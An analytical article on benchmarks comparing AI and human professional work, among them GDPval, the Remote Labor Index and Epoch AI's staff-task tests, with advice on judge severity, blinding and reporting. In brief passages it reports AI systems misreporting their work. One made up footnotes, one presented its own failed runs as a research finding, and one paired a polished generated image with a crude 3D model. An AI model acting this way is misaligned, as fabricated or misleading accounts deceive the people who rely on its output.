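OpenAI's benchmark GDPval compares AI work with human work in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created its 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task takes an expert about seven hours, so 100 new pieces of human work of this size would take about 700 hours.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts from the same occupation to rank unlabelled work on a public set of 220 tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

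A strict accountant is strict with both pieces of work, so choosing the better one removes severity. It doesn't remove differences in how readily people call a tie. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, give later results for two versions of GPT-5.2:

| | Wins | Ties | Wins and ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 with extra reasoning effort | 50% | 21% | 71% |

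The versions differ by ten points when only wins count as successes and by three when ties count too. If one occupation's experts often called ties and another's rarely did, the choice of measure could change which occupation looked better. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately for each occupation would let readers check for this.

Brand and Burnham add that some human work leaves little room for improvement. An AI can match a correct price quote but can hardly beat it, whereas it might clearly beat an average market report. A lower win rate in one occupation could therefore reflect the type of task.

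The blinding was also imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from file names but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

The public set is much better suited to comparing models overall than to comparing occupations. It has five tasks per occupation, and each model gets nine comparisons per task, or 45 per occupation. If these were independent, a success rate of 50% would have a margin of about ±15 percentage points. If the nine comparisons on each task always came out the same way, the margin would be ±44 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between, and comparing two occupations adds more uncertainty.

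### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, uses 240 real freelance projects, such as product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. Evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid freelancer delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's to be at least as good. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

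Buying old freelance work made the benchmark cheaper to build. According to Brand and Burnham, clients had paid an average of about $600 per project, and the freelancers received an average of $41 for handing over the results. An evaluator could do the same with legal memos or lesson plans, if the owners agreed and someone removed the confidential details.

Evaluators can differ in how strictly they apply "at least as good", because some will overlook a larger shortfall than others. Suppose the AI's work is on average one standard deviation worse than the freelancer's. An evaluator who accepts only work that is at least as good would pass 16% of it. One who overlooks a shortfall of a quarter of a standard deviation would pass 23%, and one who wants the AI to be better by that much would pass 11%. If one evaluator judged animation and another judged architecture, this difference in strictness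 alone could make the pass rate in one field twice the rate in the other.

Using several judges per project reduces this risk. Brand and Burnham report that the original evaluation used three, but that the number in later evaluations is not stated. The same is true of GDPval, so readers can't assume that newer results used as many judges as the original ones.

The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge for these projects. It chose a pass threshold that made the judge's overall pass rate for four earlier models match the human rate, then used the judge to score two newer models.

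| | People's rate | AI judge's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its leniency had changed with the material. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model, and noticing this required opening and inspecting the 3D file. A correction that works for one generation of models may fail for the next, so evaluators need new human scores for each generation.

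### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published three tests of whether AI could do its staff's work. As in many small in-house evaluations, the people who knew each job best decided whether the AI had done it well.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) had a single judge, the researcher Anson Ho. Ho tested AI on three tasks: rebuilding an interactive website, writing an article and publishing an article online. Ho counted a task as done if the result was good enough to use, and none of the results were.

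Because Ho judged all three tasks, differences between judges can't explain the results. But Ho may expect more of an article than of a website. Claude Code built the website, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the article with about forty comments from Ho, and ChatGPT Atlas did the publishing. So Ho's conclusion that AI was okay at writing and very bad at publishing also compares different systems with different amounts of help. The failures themselves are more convincing, because any judge should mark them as wrong. The website's economic predictions were far from the original's, and Atlas made up footnotes.

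The October test was larger. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Six models attempted each task once, with about the same information as a new employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the items in Epoch's rubrics. Neither summary identifies who scored each task or gives the number of judges, so a reader can't tell whether one person scored everything, each area had its own specialist or several people scored each output.

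The tie between the two leaders still holds in any of these cases, as long as the same people scored both models on each task, but it is imprecise. If the difference between two models typically varied by 20 percentage points from task to task, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points.

The conclusion that no model met Epoch's standard also holds. The average score was 65%, so the judges would have to be 35 points too strict to explain the shortfall, which is more than five times the standard deviation among the HealthBench physicians. Epoch is also entitled to set the standard for its own work, so a designer's strictness is part of what the task requires and not an error, though another employer might accept the same chart.

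The comparison between areas is much weaker. Hong and colleagues report that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. If each area had its own judge, and those judges varied as much as the HealthBench physicians, two areas could differ by up to about 18 points from severity alone. Even if the models did equally well in five areas, the highest and lowest scores would differ by 15 points on average. Using one judge for all five areas wouldn't make the percentages comparable either, because one rubric may contain easier items than another. Hong and colleagues warn that the scores may reflect success on the easier items.

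Their examples better support the claim that AI is worse at open-ended work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. That is a serious error no matter who scores it. The other example compares a cluttered chart from Fable 5.1 with a clean one from an Epoch designer, and judging it depends more on taste. The claim is plausible, but these scores don't establish how much worse AI is.

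Comparing the gap between two models across areas is safer than comparing their scores directly, because the judge's severity cancels from the gap within each area. For example, Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, struggled even on well-defined tasks, where the best closed models did well.

Hong (2026) tested six models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the employee standard. The six included the two models that top the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of AI ability.

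Scores from the October and November tests are comparable only if the tasks, rubrics and judges were the same. The choice of tasks alone can change the average. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. If the tasks counted equally, restoring it with a perfect score would raise an average of 65% to 68%.

Epoch could resolve much of this uncertainty by having its judges score real staff work with the same rubrics, without telling them who produced it. If employees met 80% of the design items and 95% of the coding items, a model's lower score in design might at least partly reflect a stricter judge or a harder rubric.

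### A procedure for evaluators

1. **List the comparisons to publish.** To compare models within a domain, one judge who scores all of them can be enough. To compare domains, plan for a link or for human work before hiring anyone.
2. **Choose the link.** Rotate the judges if they can score one another's material. If they can't, look for someone qualified in both fields, or write anchors on topics that both judges understand. If neither is possible, hire several judges per domain for a sample of outputs.
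3. **Test the rubric.** Have two specialists in each domain score about ten practice outputs, and rewrite any criterion that they read differently.
4. **Collect human work by one rule.** Use the same minimum experience in every domain, and allow the time and pay that are normal for the job.
5. **Mix everything together.** Spread the AI outputs, human work, anchors and a few repeats randomly over the whole project, without names.
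6. **Find the tipping points.** Calculate from the raw scores how much severity would erase each finding, and show the margins for standard deviations from 0.25 to 0.45 on a five-point scale.
7. **Adjust the scores.** Estimate the judges, models and domains in one analysis, such as the regression that Dubois and colleagues propose, and include the uncertainty about severity in the final margins. Check whether the findings change with no correction, a partial one and a full one.
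8. **Read the surprising outputs.** A judge who is unusually harsh on a few outputs may have found an error that everyone else missed.
9. **Decide what to claim.** Rank the domains only if the order holds under every reasonable assumption. Otherwise, publish the comparisons within each domain and leave the order of the domains open.

### What to publish

Each score should come with a code for the judge, such as P1 for the physician, and the judge's profession, experience and training. The code won't hide the identity of the project's only lawyer if the acknowledgements name them. The data should also include the date, the rubric version and the scores on the individual criteria, so that others can check for drift and for judges who are strict on only one of them.

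A small table of which judges scored the same outputs shows which judges can be compared. Here each judge scored 200 outputs in their own domain, and the physician and the lawyer also scored 20 anchors.

| Outputs scored by both | P1 (physician) | L1 (lawyer) | T1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 220 | 20 | 0 |
| L1 | 20 | 220 | 0 |
| T1 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The zeros show that nothing links tutoring to the other domains. Any ranking that includes tutoring therefore depends on an assumption about how strict the teacher is, and the evaluator should state that assumption.

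Raw and adjusted scores belong side by side, because readers may disagree with the adjustment. If the anchors show that the physician is 0.4 points more lenient than the lawyer, a full correction to the average of the two gives:

| | Medicine | Law | Gap | Margin due to severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 4.05 | 3.45 | 0.60 | ±0.80 |
| Adjusted scores | 3.85 | 3.65 | 0.20 | ±0.37 |

The text beside this table could say that the models scored 0.6 points lower in law, that about 0.4 points of this difference probably came from the judges, and that the evaluation did not establish in which domain the models performed worse.
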